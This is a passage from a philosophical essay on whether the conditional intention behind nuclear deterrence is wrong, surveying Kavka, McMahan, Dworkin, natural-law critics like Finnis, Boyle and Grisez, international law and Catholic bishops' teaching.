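She also can't excuse the intention by saying that she has it only to stop its condition from arising. The carjacker could say much the same, since he threatens the driver so that the driver won't refuse, and he would much rather drive away without firing. (He could also have bluffed, since drivers can't read minds, while N probably can't bluff.) So a threat isn't excused merely because it is meant to make carrying it out unnecessary.

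The two cases differ in what is demanded. Stevens wrote that a defendant cannot escape liability by making the victim comply with "a condition the defendant has no right to impose". A carjacker has no right to demand the car, but a state has a right to demand that others not attack it with nuclear weapons. If a policeman aims at a driver speeding towards a crowd and intends to shoot unless he brakes, hardly anyone would object, because shooting the driver would be justified. To resemble N, though, the case must involve a threat to somebody else. The driver might brake only if the policeman sincerely threatens to shoot the driver's small daughter in the passenger seat. The demand is still legitimate, but the girl has done nothing wrong and cannot stop the car. *Holloway* offers no guidance here, because the carjacker's demand was itself unlawful. The statute also punishes people for taking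 cars with a certain intent, not for the intent alone, whereas according to WIP the intention is wrong by itself.

### Laws against threats

International law addresses threats more directly. The United Nations Charter prohibits both the threat and the use of force, with exceptions for self-defence and action by the Security Council. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether nuclear weapons could ever be a lawful exception, and the court responded in 1996 with its *Advisory Opinion on the Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*. The judges held that threatening force is unlawful whenever using it would be. Force used in self-defence must be necessary, proportionate to the attack and consistent with humanitarian law, which protects civilians. The judges found that using nuclear weapons would generally violate humanitarian law. But they divided seven to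 seven, with the president casting the deciding vote, and reached no conclusion about a state acting in self-defence when its survival was at stake. They therefore also left open whether such a state could lawfully threaten nuclear retaliation, the threat that matters most for deterrence. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry* argues that threatening or using nuclear weapons is illegal in any circumstances.

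The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons makes no exception for a state's survival. Its members undertake never to "use or threaten to use" nuclear weapons under any circumstances, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Compliance and compatibility with the prohibitions of the TPNW*. A state that keeps the weapons for deterrence but makes no threats breaks the treaty's separate ban on possession. By November 2026, 101 states had joined or signed, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026). None of them has nuclear weapons, and Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reported that this was still true when the treaty's members met in December to review it.

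The International Court's rule against threats resembles the Wrongful Intentions Principle (WIP), since both treat something as wrong because a later act, which may never happen, would be wrong. But the rule covers only threats, including bluffs, while WIP covers only intentions, including a secret plan to destroy a city. Lawmakers also have practical reasons to ban threats, which frighten people, provoke arms races and are much easier to prove than intentions. Those reasons would justify the ban even if WIP were false.

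### Three reasons why the intention might be wrong

It is not obvious what could be wrong with an intention that nobody ever acts on. McMahan found three explanations among the critics of deterrence.

Intending an act usually makes it more likely, and N's intention does create some risk of a massacre. But anyone who objects to the intention because of its consequences must also count the lives it is expected to save. Once all the consequences are counted, the intention has no further weight of its own.

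Others say that the intention corrupts whoever has it. As an example of where this view can lead, McMahan cites J. E. Hare and Carey Joynt. They wrote that the mental health of the crews who bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki was in a sense sacrificed to the general welfare, and that one must weigh this wrong to the crews against the benefits of deterrence. They did not mention the people who were bombed. McMahan adds that if intending murder does corrupt people, this is most likely because the intention was already wrong.

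That leaves the answer that the intention is wrong in itself, which McMahan takes to be what critics of deterrence normally mean.

### McMahan's dilemma

McMahan then asks whether the prohibition on the intention is absolute or whether good consequences can outweigh it. Anthony Kenny, who opposed deterrence, wrote that its supporters would argue that the willingness to commit a massacre is "a slight and almost metaphysical evil" to weigh against peace and independence. Kenny rejected this reasoning, but McMahan thinks it is quite cogent if the prohibition has exceptions and deterrence offers the best hope of peace and freedom.

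McMahan argues that if the prohibition is absolute, a successful policy of deterrence is just as wrong as using the weapons. He reasons that the strength of a duty, the wrongness of breaking it and the circumstances that excuse breaking it all vary together. The duty not to murder is stronger than the duty not to lie, so murder is worse than lying and fewer things could excuse it. Nothing excuses breaking an absolute duty, so all absolute duties are equally strong and equally wrong to break. McMahan allows that using the weapons would still have worse results and show a more depraved character. But deterrence and use would be equally wrong as acts, and he finds this absurd.

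He also doubts that the critics believe it themselves. Nobody would propose to withdraw gradually from a policy of actually burning cities, yet Barrie Paskins, who condemned deterrence as immoral, recommended deep cuts in the Western arsenal instead of immediate disarmament. Paskins compared the West to an adulterer whose mistress might kill herself if he left her abruptly.

The argument for equal wrongness seems to me the weak part of the dilemma. An absolute prohibition is one that nothing justifies breaking, but some violations can still be worse than others. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, makes this point by imagining someone who fires a six-chamber pistol at a baby. Loading five bullets would be better than loading six, but both are forbidden. Similarly, intending a nuclear massacre and carrying one out could both be impermissible, with the massacre far worse. An absolutist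 can therefore be consistent, even though Paskins may not have been.

### When intention and risk come apart

McMahan gives two counterexamples that don't depend on the dilemma. In one, two small undemocratic countries, Sinceria and Incertia, face the same hostile nuclear power. Sinceria's leaders intend to retaliate if it attacks. Incertia's leaders have heard the moral argument against this intention, so they deliberately leave the question undecided. They believe retaliation would be wrong, but they know they might retaliate anyway under the pressure of an attack. The enemy senses their hesitation and is more likely to attack Incertia.

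Suppose Sinceria has a 1% chance of being attacked and would certainly retaliate, while Incertia has a 4% chance and would retaliate half the time. Incertia is then twice as likely to use its weapons (2% versus 1%), but under the Wrongful Intentions Principle only Sinceria is in the wrong.

The other counterexample involves a head of state who alone can release the weapons and knows she never would. Without a deterrent, her country will probably suffer a nuclear attack; with one, the danger is negligible. She bluffs, which requires deceiving her own officers, so they sincerely intend to fire if she orders it. Her weapons put no one at risk. But her policy can work only if the officers have the forbidden intention, so if that intention is absolutely prohibited, the policy is too. McMahan thinks bluffing would be permissible for her, and even her duty.

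Dworkin replies that the officers intend to obey orders, as soldiers everywhere do, rather than to retaliate. This is not very convincing, because a gangster's bodyguard who will shoot whomever his boss points at has a conditional intention to commit murder, even if he thinks of it as loyalty. Dworkin has a stronger argument about the leader, who isn't willing to injure the innocent and whose plan does not expose them to danger. If she does wrong, she does so by giving her officers a bad intention, which a critic of deterrence could regard as a much smaller wrong or as none.

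McMahan concludes that critics should object to the risk instead. He prefers the principle that, other things being equal, it is wrong to risk doing something wrong, or to support a policy that risks someone's doing it in one's name. This principle counts against Incertia as well as Sinceria, but not against the leader who will never fire. McMahan accepts the odd result that her citizens, who don't know she is bluffing, could not rightly support her policy.

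The principle is still not consequentialist, because it requires people to avoid the risk of committing a massacre themselves, not to minimize the number of massacres in the world. N's intention creates such a risk, so the principle counts against it. But McMahan concedes that this objection could be overridden if the alternative had much worse consequences. An opponent of deterrence who adopts his principle therefore has to argue about probabilities that nobody knows, and WIP was supposed to make such arguments unnecessary.

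### Using the innocent as a means

Dworkin thinks risk alone leaves something out. He compares six policies, two of which rely on imaginary machines that can redirect half an enemy's missiles in flight.

| Policy | What happens after an attack | Dworkin's view |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The state retaliates, as it intended | Wrong |
| Bluff | The state does nothing, as it had secretly decided | Permissible |
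| Retaliation machine | A device launches the state's missiles automatically | Wrong |
| Mere possession | The state decides then, having openly made no plan | Doubtful |
| Autoretaliator | A device sends half the enemy's missiles to the enemy's cities | Wrong |
| Bounce-back | A device sends half the enemy's missiles back to wherever they came from | Permissible |

The important comparison is between the last two. If the enemy keeps its missiles near its cities, both devices might kill the same civilians with the same probability. For a consequentialist, it then makes no moral difference that only one of them was aimed at civilians. Dworkin asks what each owner would have to do if the enemy moved its people out of the cities. The owner of the autoretaliator would have to find them and aim at them again, because the plan works only if they are in danger. The owner of the bounce-back device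 could leave it alone. If the enemy moved its missiles into the desert, the bounce-back device would kill hardly any civilians and protect its owner just as well.

This is a good test of what somebody intends, but its moral importance is less certain. Dworkin admits that his view would allow a device that deflected the missiles onto Switzerland, since the Swiss are no less responsible for the attack than the enemy's civilians. Many people would think that whether such a device is permissible also depends on how many Swiss it would kill.

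Dworkin also reverses the usual order of argument. Under WIP, an act's wrongness makes it wrong to intend the act. Dworkin thinks a justified threat sometimes makes the act permissible. Suppose a government announces that drunk drivers will pay into a fund for the victims of road accidents. A drunk driver who injures nobody then has no complaint about paying, because he knew about the fine, could have avoided it and had no right to drive drunk. The government could not justifiably have taken his money without the announcement. Holloway's victims also knew about the threat and could avoid being shot, but they had a right to keep their cars. A child in the rival's capital cannot avoid retaliation, so Dworkin thinks the state is not entitled to threaten her and, for that reason, may not bomb her.

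Dworkin considers whether the threat might be justified to her as for her own good, because fear of nuclear war may prevent conventional wars in which she would have been more likely to die. He knows of no evidence for this. He adds that people can reasonably impose a danger on someone for her own good only within a community where she has some control over those who impose it, and she has no control over a foreign government.

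The American theologian Paul Ramsey had made a similar objection in the 1960s. He imagined a holiday weekend when nobody dies on the roads because the authorities have tied a baby to the front bumper of every car, and everyone drives with extreme care. Ramsey thought it would be wrong to regulate traffic this way even if it worked perfectly, because it uses innocent lives as a mere means of restraining the drivers. On this view, a state that threatens an enemy's cities is holding their inhabitants hostage.

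Michael Walzer replied in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that the babies are captives, whereas people under threat from a foreign power's missiles lead ordinary lives. But discomfort is surely not the main thing wrong with the scheme, since most parents would still object if every baby slept comfortably on the bumper.

Ramsey's objection doesn't depend on WIP, because the authorities don't intend any baby to die, even conditionally, and would be horrified if one did. The objection therefore applies to a state that leaves retaliation to a machine, and it explains why a policy can wrong people who are never hurt. It is less clear that the objection should always prevail. Traffic on a holiday weekend kills hundreds of people, while a war could kill a hundred million. Someone who would never tie a baby to a bumper to save hundreds might hesitate to refuse if the babies would otherwise probably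 die in a war.

### Do intentions matter at all?

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that a person's intention generally has no fundamental bearing on whether an act is permissible, though it does affect how much the person is to blame. Markoč (2016) defends the same view in *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, partly with the example of a man who wrongly buys rat poison in order to kill his wife. The purchase seems equally wrong if he buys the poison for the rats but foresees that he will very probably end up using it on his wife, although he doesn't yet intend to kill her. This suggests that the intention to kill isn't what makes the purchase wrong in the first case.

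Scanlon explains that in both cases the man knowingly makes a murder easier to commit, just as he would by buying poison for a neighbour with the same plan. Markoč accepts this but denies that the purchase is wrong only because it adds risk. If the man had another poison at home that he would certainly have used instead, the purchase would put his wife in no more danger, but it would still be wrong.

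If this is right, WIP rests on a confusion between judging people and judging what they may do. N's leader may be a worse person for intending a massacre, but it doesn't follow that she acts wrongly in forming the intention. Kavka said much the same to his critics. Even on this view, deterrence needs a justification, because a state that builds missiles, trains crews and draws up lists of cities makes a massacre easier to commit.

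Markoč suggests that some people believe intentions affect permissibility because they are used to criminal law, where an intention can turn a lesser offence into a greater one. *Holloway* is such a case, and it shows that a conditional intention can make a robber more culpable, which is compatible with Scanlon's view. But the argument about the poison concerns acts of preparation. Markoč expressly leaves aside whether merely planning a murder could be impermissible, which is closer to the claim in WIP. He also admits that his case rests largely on the failure of the arguments for the opposite view.

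### The commitment already made

Defenders of WIP can answer that a conditional intention is a commitment someone has already made, not just a prediction about what she will do. Given that commitment, only luck or other people can prevent the killing. Holloway's accomplice deserves no credit for the drivers' survival, because they saved themselves by giving up their keys. Likewise, if N's rival never attacks, the people in the rival's cities will owe their lives to their own government's caution, not to restraint by N's leader.

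This reply also somewhat weakens the Sinceria and Incertia example. Under WIP, it is wrong to intend a massacre, but other things can be wrong too, so its defenders can condemn Incertia's leaders for recklessness. They still cannot advise those leaders to resolve to retaliate, and an absolutist has to accept this even though, on the figures above, such a resolution would halve the chance of the leaders ever committing a massacre.

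*Nuclear Deterrence and Wrongful Intentions*, a dissertation from the University of Wisconsin, goes further and argues that any moral theory that can guide action must include WIP, so rejecting it is incoherent. It is certainly strange for a theory to direct a leader to resolve on Monday to do what it will forbid her to do on Tuesday. But Kavka had already granted that a good and rational leader could not follow such advice, and advice can be coherent even if some people cannot follow it. *Analysis of the morality of intention in nuclear deterrence*, a doctoral thesis from the last years of the Cold War, takes the opposite side. It proposes a Principle of Double Intention, modelled on double effect, which permits some undertakings that require an immoral intention. Double effect is a poor model here, since N's intention is a means and not a side effect.

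The point about commitment shows that N's leader cannot disown the massacre merely because it never happened. But to show that she was wrong to form the intention, a defender of WIP must explain why no amount of good could justify such a commitment, even when nothing else would have prevented a nuclear attack. The Catholic critics of deterrence looked for that explanation in a natural law account of how people shape themselves by their choices.

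## The natural-law argument against the Western deterrent

John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez (1987), in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism*, gave the fullest version of that account. Finnis was a constitutional lawyer, Boyle a philosopher and Grisez a theologian, and all three were Catholics working in the natural law tradition, which holds that anyone who reasons well can know the basic principles of morality, with or without religious faith. They were also anti-communists who expected the Soviet Union to dominate a disarmed West. They nevertheless concluded that the West must give up its nuclear deterrent at once. Their argument runs as follows:

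1. It is always wrong to kill innocent people intentionally, whether as an end or as a means.
2. The Western deterrent includes threats to destroy Soviet cities and, in the last resort, Soviet society.
3. Maintaining the deterrent involves a real intention to carry out those threats if the occasion arises.
4. It is wrong to intend, even conditionally, what it would be wrong to do.
5. Maintaining the deterrent is therefore wrong, and the West must give it up whatever the consequences.

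The fourth step, the Wrongful Intentions Principle (WIP), is the step Kavka rejects. Catholic defenders of deterrence mostly accepted it, so they had to argue that the policy did not involve the intention, or that carrying it out need not be murder.

### Murder and the willingness to murder

The argument goes back to Anscombe. In 1956 she tried to stop Oxford from giving an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombing of Japan. As Tollefsen (2022) recounts in *The Problem with Nuclear Deterrence*, she held that the bombings were murder. She meant that nobody should even consider them, not just that murder counts heavily against a plan, so it was beside the point whether the bombs had saved lives.

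In her 1961 essay, Anscombe explained why people had stopped recognizing this prohibition. Pacifists had taught them that all killing in war is wicked, and people who saw no way to avoid wickedness set no limits to it. Catholics had inherited a different mistake from the seventeenth century, when some theologians treated an intention as an inner act that one can produce at will. On that theory, a servant may hold the ladder for his thieving master, provided he directs his intention to keeping his job. But on Anscombe's view, people also intend the means they choose, so a government that keeps the peace by planning a massacre cannot say that it intends only peace.

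The British philosopher Anthony Kenny, in *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), applied this to conditional intentions. It is all right to intend to imprison someone if a court convicts him, because it would then be all right to imprison him. But if nothing could ever justify an act, adding a condition does not make the intention to do it innocent. Kenny discusses a question that *The Times* attributed to the priest Gerard Hughes: if it is my duty to prevent certain circumstances, and I can be sure of preventing them only by intending to do something immoral if they arise, is that intention clearly immoral? Bishop B. C. Butler answered that nobody can intend to respond to a situation he is certain will never occur, and that deterrence offers no such certainty. Kenny found this decisive. Butler's answer does show that the intention is real, but if Hughes had written "very likely" instead of "sure",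 he would have been asking Kavka's question, which Butler's answer would not have addressed.

Kenny conceded that a president or prime minister may have no settled intention to retaliate, and that deterrence requires only a willingness to do so, in the sense of keeping the option open. But he argued that keeping the option open is also wrong, because to call an act absolutely wrong is to say that it is not an option. This version of the principle would condemn the leaders of McMahan's Incertia, who deliberately leave undecided whether to retaliate, as well as those of Sinceria. It therefore avoids the awkward result that only Sinceria, the country less likely to commit a massacre, is in the wrong.

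The chain of command troubled Kenny most. A nation has the power to destroy an enemy's people only if individuals are ready to do it when ordered. Kenny thought soldiering an honourable profession, and he reported that every member of the armed forces he had spoken to deeply hoped the order would never come. He found it horrible that a good serviceman now had to be willing to commit murder on a gigantic scale.

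Kenny also denied that it was unworldly to worry about states of mind in peacetime. In the Second World War cabinets had time to reconsider their plans, but an American president would have about 30 minutes to verify a missile attack and choose a reply, so people would probably do what they had prepared themselves to do. Kenny liked to ask defenders of deterrence what they thought they should do if it failed. He considered a friend who said that one must carry out the threat "a man with murder in his heart", but a friend who said "surrender" agreed with him on the fundamentals, and they could go on to discuss risk and expense.

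### What American officials said they would do

Much of the evidence about policy comes from the annual reports in which American defense secretaries ask Congress for money. In *Nuclear Deterrence and Christian Vocation*, Finnis finds two threats in these reports. One is to swap cities, destroying a Soviet city if the Soviets destroy a Western one. The other is final retaliation, a blow against Soviet society as a whole once the West has nothing left to defend. Harold Brown's 1979 report contains both. Brown wrote that cities could not be excluded from the target list, because the United States had to be able to attack them both to deter attacks on its own cities and "as the final retaliation" if deterrence failed.

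Officials described the deterrent more mildly to Catholics than to other audiences. While the American bishops were drafting their 1983 letter on war and peace, the national security adviser, William Clark, assured them that the United States did not target civilians "as such". Days before the bishops adopted the letter, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told a Senate committee that American forces must be able to retaliate against everything the Soviets valued highly, listing "their urban industrial society" first. President Reagan was blunter in 1985, summing up the threat as "if they kill our people, we'll kill theirs".

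Finnis did not think it mattered where the bombs were aimed. The planners of the Hiroshima bombing picked a point beside an army camp, but they wanted to shock Japan into surrender by destroying a city. Everyone who died there, including the soldiers, died as an inhabitant of that city. The same would be true of a city swap. Final retaliation would come after the war was lost, when in Finnis's view there are no combatants left, only innocent people and criminals, and nobody may kill the criminals without a trial. This goes a little too far, since a Soviet army might still be advancing, but a strike meant to punish Soviet society would not become defensive just because it also hit that army.

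In his review, *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality, and Realism/A Fighting Chance*, James Turner Johnson thought the book's argument compelling on its own terms but wrong, because its account of innocence conflated the absolute rule against killing the innocent with a principle that grew out of prudence. Armies may have begun to spare civilians partly for prudent reasons, but it is hard to see how that would make a Russian infant a legitimate target.

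To show that the intention is real, *The Moral Implications of a Nuclear Deterrent* (Grisez 1982) quotes the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wrote that deterrence depends on "assured capability and manifest will". Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, had also written that an aggressor must believe the American will to retaliate "is in fact unwavering". The 1987 book adds a line from Eisenhower's memoirs, "My intention was firm", which Hanink quotes in *Thou Shalt Not Do Nuclear Murder, Nor Intend To*. A bluffing government would say the same things, so the argument relies more on the thousands of people who build, fund and operate the system, and who cannot all be bluffing. It treats deterrence as a public act whose intention is fixed by the policy that officials announce and Congress pays for, whatever the president privately thinks.

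### How an intention shapes the person who has it

Finnis, Boyle and Grisez believe that a wrongful intention damages whoever has it. Unlike the critics McMahan attacked, they do not treat this damage as a harmful effect to be weighed alongside the deaths of the victims. In Hanink's summary, an act has an outer side, which shapes the world, and an inner side, which shapes the agent. Someone who decides to kill the innocent if certain conditions are met already has the character of a murderer, even if something later prevents the killing.

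Grisez argues that human life is good in itself and not merely useful, so a person who chooses to kill turns his will against that good, while a morally good will must be open to everything that makes people's lives complete. The choice is therefore wrong as soon as he makes it. Grisez imagines a terrorist with a bomb who is ready to kill himself and others if the authorities refuse his demands, but who hopes they will give in and nobody will die. Grisez considers him a murderer all the same, because the condition limits only when he will act on his willingness to kill, not the willingness itself. The terrorist can still repent, but he would then be giving up a choice he had really made.

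Hanink reports a closer parallel from the 1987 book. A bank robber takes a hostage and resolves to kill her if the guards attack. He expects that they won't, doesn't want to kill her, and makes the threat only to keep them back. The same is true of those who maintain a nuclear deterrent. The robber, like the carjacker in *Holloway*, has no right to what he demands, but on this view a rightful demand would not make his intention any less murderous.

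Kavka could agree with nearly all of this, since he faults the character of a leader who intends a massacre, but not her choice to form the intention. Natural lawyers reject this distinction because they hold that forming an intention is itself a choice, and that making oneself ready to murder is choosing against human life. Kavka's leader would protest that she formed the intention in order to save millions of lives, so her will is hardly closed to the good of life. Natural lawyers answer that she has made some people's deaths part of her plan for protecting others. This describes her position accurately, but it gives no independent reason to think that such a plan is always wrong.

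### Quinlan's flies

Michael Quinlan, a senior British defence official and a Catholic, tried to answer the argument through the doctrine of double effect. Quinlan (1987), in *The Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence*, accepted deterrence but argued that the American bishops could not sensibly tolerate the possession of nuclear weapons while condemning virtually all use of them. A defender of deterrence who agrees has to show that some uses would be permissible. Quinlan admitted that nuclear strikes would unavoidably kill innocent people, but thought these deaths could be morally tolerable as side effects. Brian Wicker (2011), in *On Nuclear Deterrence*, concluded from Quinlan's letters that his primary concern was to prevent war.

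Quinlan gave the example of a man driving down a motorway who unavoidably kills some flies on his windscreen, though killing flies is no part of what he is doing. Wicker (2009), in *Double Effect*, applied the example to a nuclear strike on the Soviet naval headquarters near Murmansk, a legitimate military target that Cold War planners apparently had in mind. If Quinlan is right, the families living on the base are like the flies, and their deaths would be regrettable but no part of the attack.

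Wicker replied that this depends on how one describes the action. Suppose a friend, Fred, wants flies for his research, and the driver agrees to collect some on his windscreen. Killing flies is now part of what he is doing. Suppose the law also protects bees, and anyone driving down this motorway is certain to hit some. The driver cannot say that he intended to kill only the flies, because he and Fred both knew that bees would die, and both are answerable. In the nuclear case the flies are the enemy's sailors and the bees are their families. An order to kill only combatants would be impossible to obey, and an order to explode the bomb anyway would be an order to kill the innocent. Wicker allowed one exception. If a net over the windscreen kept out most of the bees, the deaths of the few that got through would be genuine side effects, though there must not be too many, but he knew of nothing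 that would similarly protect the families at Murmansk.

Wicker's argument proves too much, because if knowing that someone will certainly die were enough to make the death intended, nobody could ever accept a certain death as a side effect. Yet people commonly think it can be permissible to bomb a military target while foreseeing that civilians nearby will die, and *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Moschella 2023) gives this as a standard use of the doctrine. Fred and the driver are answerable for the bees, but people can be answerable for results they did not intend, which is why double effect includes a test of proportion. Dworkin's test of intention is better. If the families had left Murmansk the day before, the strike would have achieved its purpose just as well, so their deaths are not the means. The strike may still be grossly disproportionate,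 and Wicker's demand for a net is a demand about proportion.

Grisez has a better reply, because he looks at the threat instead of the strike. He argues that even if every American weapon were aimed at a military target, the deaths of millions of civilians would be an essential part of the harm that the United States threatens, since the prospect of those deaths is what deters. Deaths that would be incidental to the attack are therefore a means of deterrence. According to official estimates that Hanink cites from the 1987 book, an American attack on nuclear forces and other military and economic targets would have promptly killed between 55 and 110 million Soviet citizens, or 20 to 40 percent of the population. If the Soviet government could have moved all those people to safety, a strike on the naval headquarters would have worked just as well, but the threat would have lost much of its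 power. A defender might answer that Soviet leaders cared more about their army and their hold on power than about their people. If so, deterrence did not need the civilian deaths, and Grisez's point fails. American planners do not seem to have believed this about Soviet leaders, as the Joint Chiefs wanted retaliation "focused on Soviet values", which in strategic jargon meant people and property as distinct from military forces.

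### Could a limited threat be enough?

A deterrent might threaten only what a just war would allow. Kenny called this the most powerful ethical defence available. He accepted that some uses of nuclear weapons would be legitimate in themselves, such as intercepting missiles, attacking submarines with depth charges or firing a demonstration shot over an uninhabited area. No one claims that such threats alone would deter a superpower. The serious proposal is to threaten to cripple the enemy's armies, transport and command while leaving most of the population alive.

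Kenny doubted that anyone could keep the damage so low. Planners of a 1981 British exercise assumed that bombs hit five targets around the edge of inner London but none inside it. A later study estimated that five million people in the London area would die within two months. Kenny expected a strike on the Warsaw Pact to kill tens of millions. Some defenders pointed out that the war against Hitler had cost more lives than that. Kenny thought the comparison grotesque because Hitler's side had done most of the killing, and even the deaths the Allies caused were not all justified.

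Moreover, the Soviets would still have nuclear weapons. Defenders of the limited threat said that the Soviets would be responsible for any further escalation, and would probably hold back to save their own cities. Kenny answered that a government shares the responsibility for a reply it could foresee. He also pointed out that the Soviets would hold back, and the limited threat would be safe, only if they feared an all-out attack on their population. The defenders agreed that such an attack would be immoral and said they were not threatening it.

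This is a strong answer for the superpowers of the 1980s. It is weaker where the opponent has few or no nuclear weapons, or where the target is a fleet far out at sea. The Jesuit John Langan argued that if even one use is justifiable in principle, so is possession. Richard McCormick, in *Nuclear Deterrence and the Problem of Intention*, asked how the abstract possibility of a clean strike could justify keeping an arsenal unrelated to such a strike. McCormick's objection applies to the arsenals that existed, but not to every arsenal a state might build. Tollefsen, who defends the 1987 argument, concedes that tactical nuclear weapons might have a place in a permissible deterrent.

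### Weighing the outcomes

A consequentialist can accept the argument about intentions and still say that deterrence is the lesser evil. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez reply that neither outcome can be called the lesser evil, because the two are incommensurable, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale. Kenny gives a typical example of the calculation they object to. Suppose nuclear war is ten times as bad as communist domination, disarmament makes domination virtually certain, and deterrence carries a 1% risk of war. The expected evil is then 1 for disarming and 0.1 for deterring, which makes deterrence "10 times as rational". But nobody has measured political freedom and human lives in the same units, so the factor of ten is made up. Grisez says that people who reason this way choose first and then call whatever they have chosen the lesser evil.

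Hanink adds that consequentialists can argue just as well for disarmament. They can say that accidents will happen sooner or later, that more countries will acquire the weapons, and that democracy is more likely to survive Soviet rule than a nuclear winter. This is a fair point, but it concerns uncertainty, not incommensurability. If people knew the probabilities, they could settle which policy would kill fewer people. They would still not know how many deaths the loss of liberty is worth, and only that problem would come from the lack of a common scale.

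McCormick thought the argument would "bite back" at Grisez. Just war theory requires that the good a war achieves be proportionate to the harm, so anyone who applies it has to compare freedom with lives, for example by asking whether it was proportionate for the Russians to lose twenty million people defending their country. If such questions have no rational answer, Grisez cannot say when a war of self-defence has become disproportionate.

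Grisez had anticipated this. He thought most talk of proportion is about just cause or right intention, and that what remains is fairness. Leaders must not impose on their own citizens misery they would not accept as ordinary citizens. They must also treat an enemy's people as they would want the enemy's leaders to treat their own, even when the harm is a side effect. "In such cases," he wrote, "proportionality reduces to the Golden Rule." McCormick asked why leaders would not want such harm done to their own people, if not because it would outweigh the good. Grisez could reply that a person can know which burdens he would accept without believing he has measured anything. But if he allows such comparisons, he can hardly dismiss them as mere rationalization when others make them about deterrence.

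The argument is also much less plausible when the same good is at stake on both sides. In the invented figures given earlier for Kavka's nation N, deterrence reduced expected deaths from 10 million to 2 million. One may think it wrong to save the 8 million by intending a massacre, but it is hard to believe that 2 million deaths are in no sense a lesser evil than 10 million. In such a case the objection to deterrence has to rest entirely on the prohibition on murder.

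Incommensurability does not establish that prohibition either. The falsity of consequentialism does not imply that some things are wrong whatever their consequences, though a reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought it did. Nozick and Nagel were not consequentialists, yet they allowed an exception in a catastrophe, as did Michael Walzer, who argued that Britain faced such an emergency when it bombed German cities. If outcomes cannot be ranked, one defence of deterrence fails, but so does the objection that deterrence does more harm than good. The case against deterrence then depends on Grisez's account of the will.

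### Conquest or war

The authors acknowledged how much harm disarmament might do. Grisez had no doubt that the Soviet Union would reduce the Western nations to puppets and might fight terrible wars to subdue other rivals, such as China. Finnis warned that voters who disarmed without facing this would probably change their minds when Soviet domination came close, and that their demands to rearm might bring on the war they feared. The review in The New York Review of Books suggested that mad leaders might take power in the disarmed countries and rebuild the arsenals, leaving innocent people in more danger than before. It also argued that the authors were too gloomy about the Soviet Union, which looked socially and economically weak and might one day collapse. Their worst-case forecast had not allowed for the Soviet collapse that came in 1991.

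Crisis Magazine's *Just Say No*, a hostile review subtitled "The Catholic Case for Surrender", predicted that Finnis, Boyle and Grisez's book would delight supporters of unilateral disarmament who rejected its moral method on every other subject. Many people think deterrence is a moral duty because there is a duty to protect citizens. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez accept the duty to protect but deny that a serious duty always comes with a permissible means of fulfilling it. Doctors have a duty to care for patients with kidney failure, but they may not take kidneys from unwilling healthy people, even if the patients will otherwise die. Grisez reasoned the same way about communism, offering the slogan "Better anything than mortal sin" in place of "better red than dead".

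The kidney example supports a prohibition in ordinary cases. It is less persuasive when millions of lives are at stake and the wrongful act is an intention that will probably never be carried out. Defenders of the absolute prohibition would answer that an exception for large numbers makes it no longer absolute. That is true, but their opponents are arguing for a prohibition that allows such exceptions.

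Finnis argued that citizens who reject the deterrent cannot support any national policy that relies on the balance of power it maintains, even a good and urgent one. In his view they may still pay taxes, because the government spends the money on many things and the share that goes to weapons is an unwanted side effect. To keep out a worse candidate, they may also vote for one who supports deterrence. Hanink, otherwise an admirer of the book, found this last concession too easy. Tollefsen, writing after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, was more worried about foreign policy. He saw that a state without nuclear weapons may have to give in to "the bully with the nuclear weapons", and did not claim to know how it could then protect the innocent. Finnis thought a Christian could no longer take part in the highest decisions of national leadership in a nuclear state. He added that this was his own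 judgment and that the Church had not yet given one.

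## The American bishops' letter of 1983 and papal teaching since

Finnis, Boyle and Grisez disagreed with the U.S. National Conference of Catholic Bishops, which had set out its position four years earlier in *The Challenge of Peace* (1983). The bishops agreed that nobody may intend to kill innocent people to prevent a war, but they accepted nuclear deterrence for the time being. The Vatican has since turned against deterrence, though mostly for reasons other than intention.

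The bishops appointed a committee in November 1980 and discussed three drafts before approving the letter by 238 votes to 9, according to the United States Catholic Conference (1983). They warned readers that its statements did not all carry the same authority. The principle that protects noncombatants binds every Catholic, but the acceptance of deterrence was a judgment about how to apply such principles to the facts, and Catholics who assessed the facts differently could disagree.

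### Acceptable as a step towards disarmament

In 1965 the Second Vatican Council, a meeting of the world's Catholic bishops, condemned the indiscriminate destruction of cities. It did not judge deterrence, but observed that many people thought it the best available way to keep "peace of a sort". The American bishops did judge it in 1979, when Cardinal John Krol testified for them in support of an arms treaty with the Soviet Union. Crisis Magazine's *The Apostolic Mission of Catholic Bishops in the Political Order* quotes his main points. He said the declared intent to use strategic nuclear weapons was wrong, but the bishops would tolerate possession as the lesser evil while negotiations moved towards eliminating deterrence. If hope of eliminating it disappeared, the Church would almost certainly have to condemn possession too.

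Krol held that a government may keep the missiles for now but may not intend to fire them. It is hard to see how a government could follow this position, since the declared intent to fire them was supposed to deter the Soviet Union.

In June 1982, while the committee was at work, John Paul II sent a message to a United Nations session on disarmament. In *Message of His Holiness Pope John Paul II to the General Assembly* (1982), he wrote that deterrence based on a balance of forces "may still be judged morally acceptable" as a step towards disarmament, not an end in itself. He attributed the arms race to mutual distrust. No government admits to planning a war, but each fears that others may be planning one and arms itself to respond. The search for balance then easily becomes a search for superiority. He called deterrence a minimum, always exposed to "the real danger of explosion", and thought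 the only realistic way out was to negotiate balanced, simultaneous and internationally controlled reductions.

John Paul did not mention the intention to retaliate, and his condition fits badly with the Wrongful Intentions Principle (WIP). If a government intends to massacre a city's inhabitants in the event of war, progress in negotiations does not make that intention innocent. The condition makes sense only if a good enough prospect can outweigh the evil of deterrence, or if a state can deter without the forbidden intention. The American bishops adopted the pope's condition and added the principle.

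### What the bishops asked Washington

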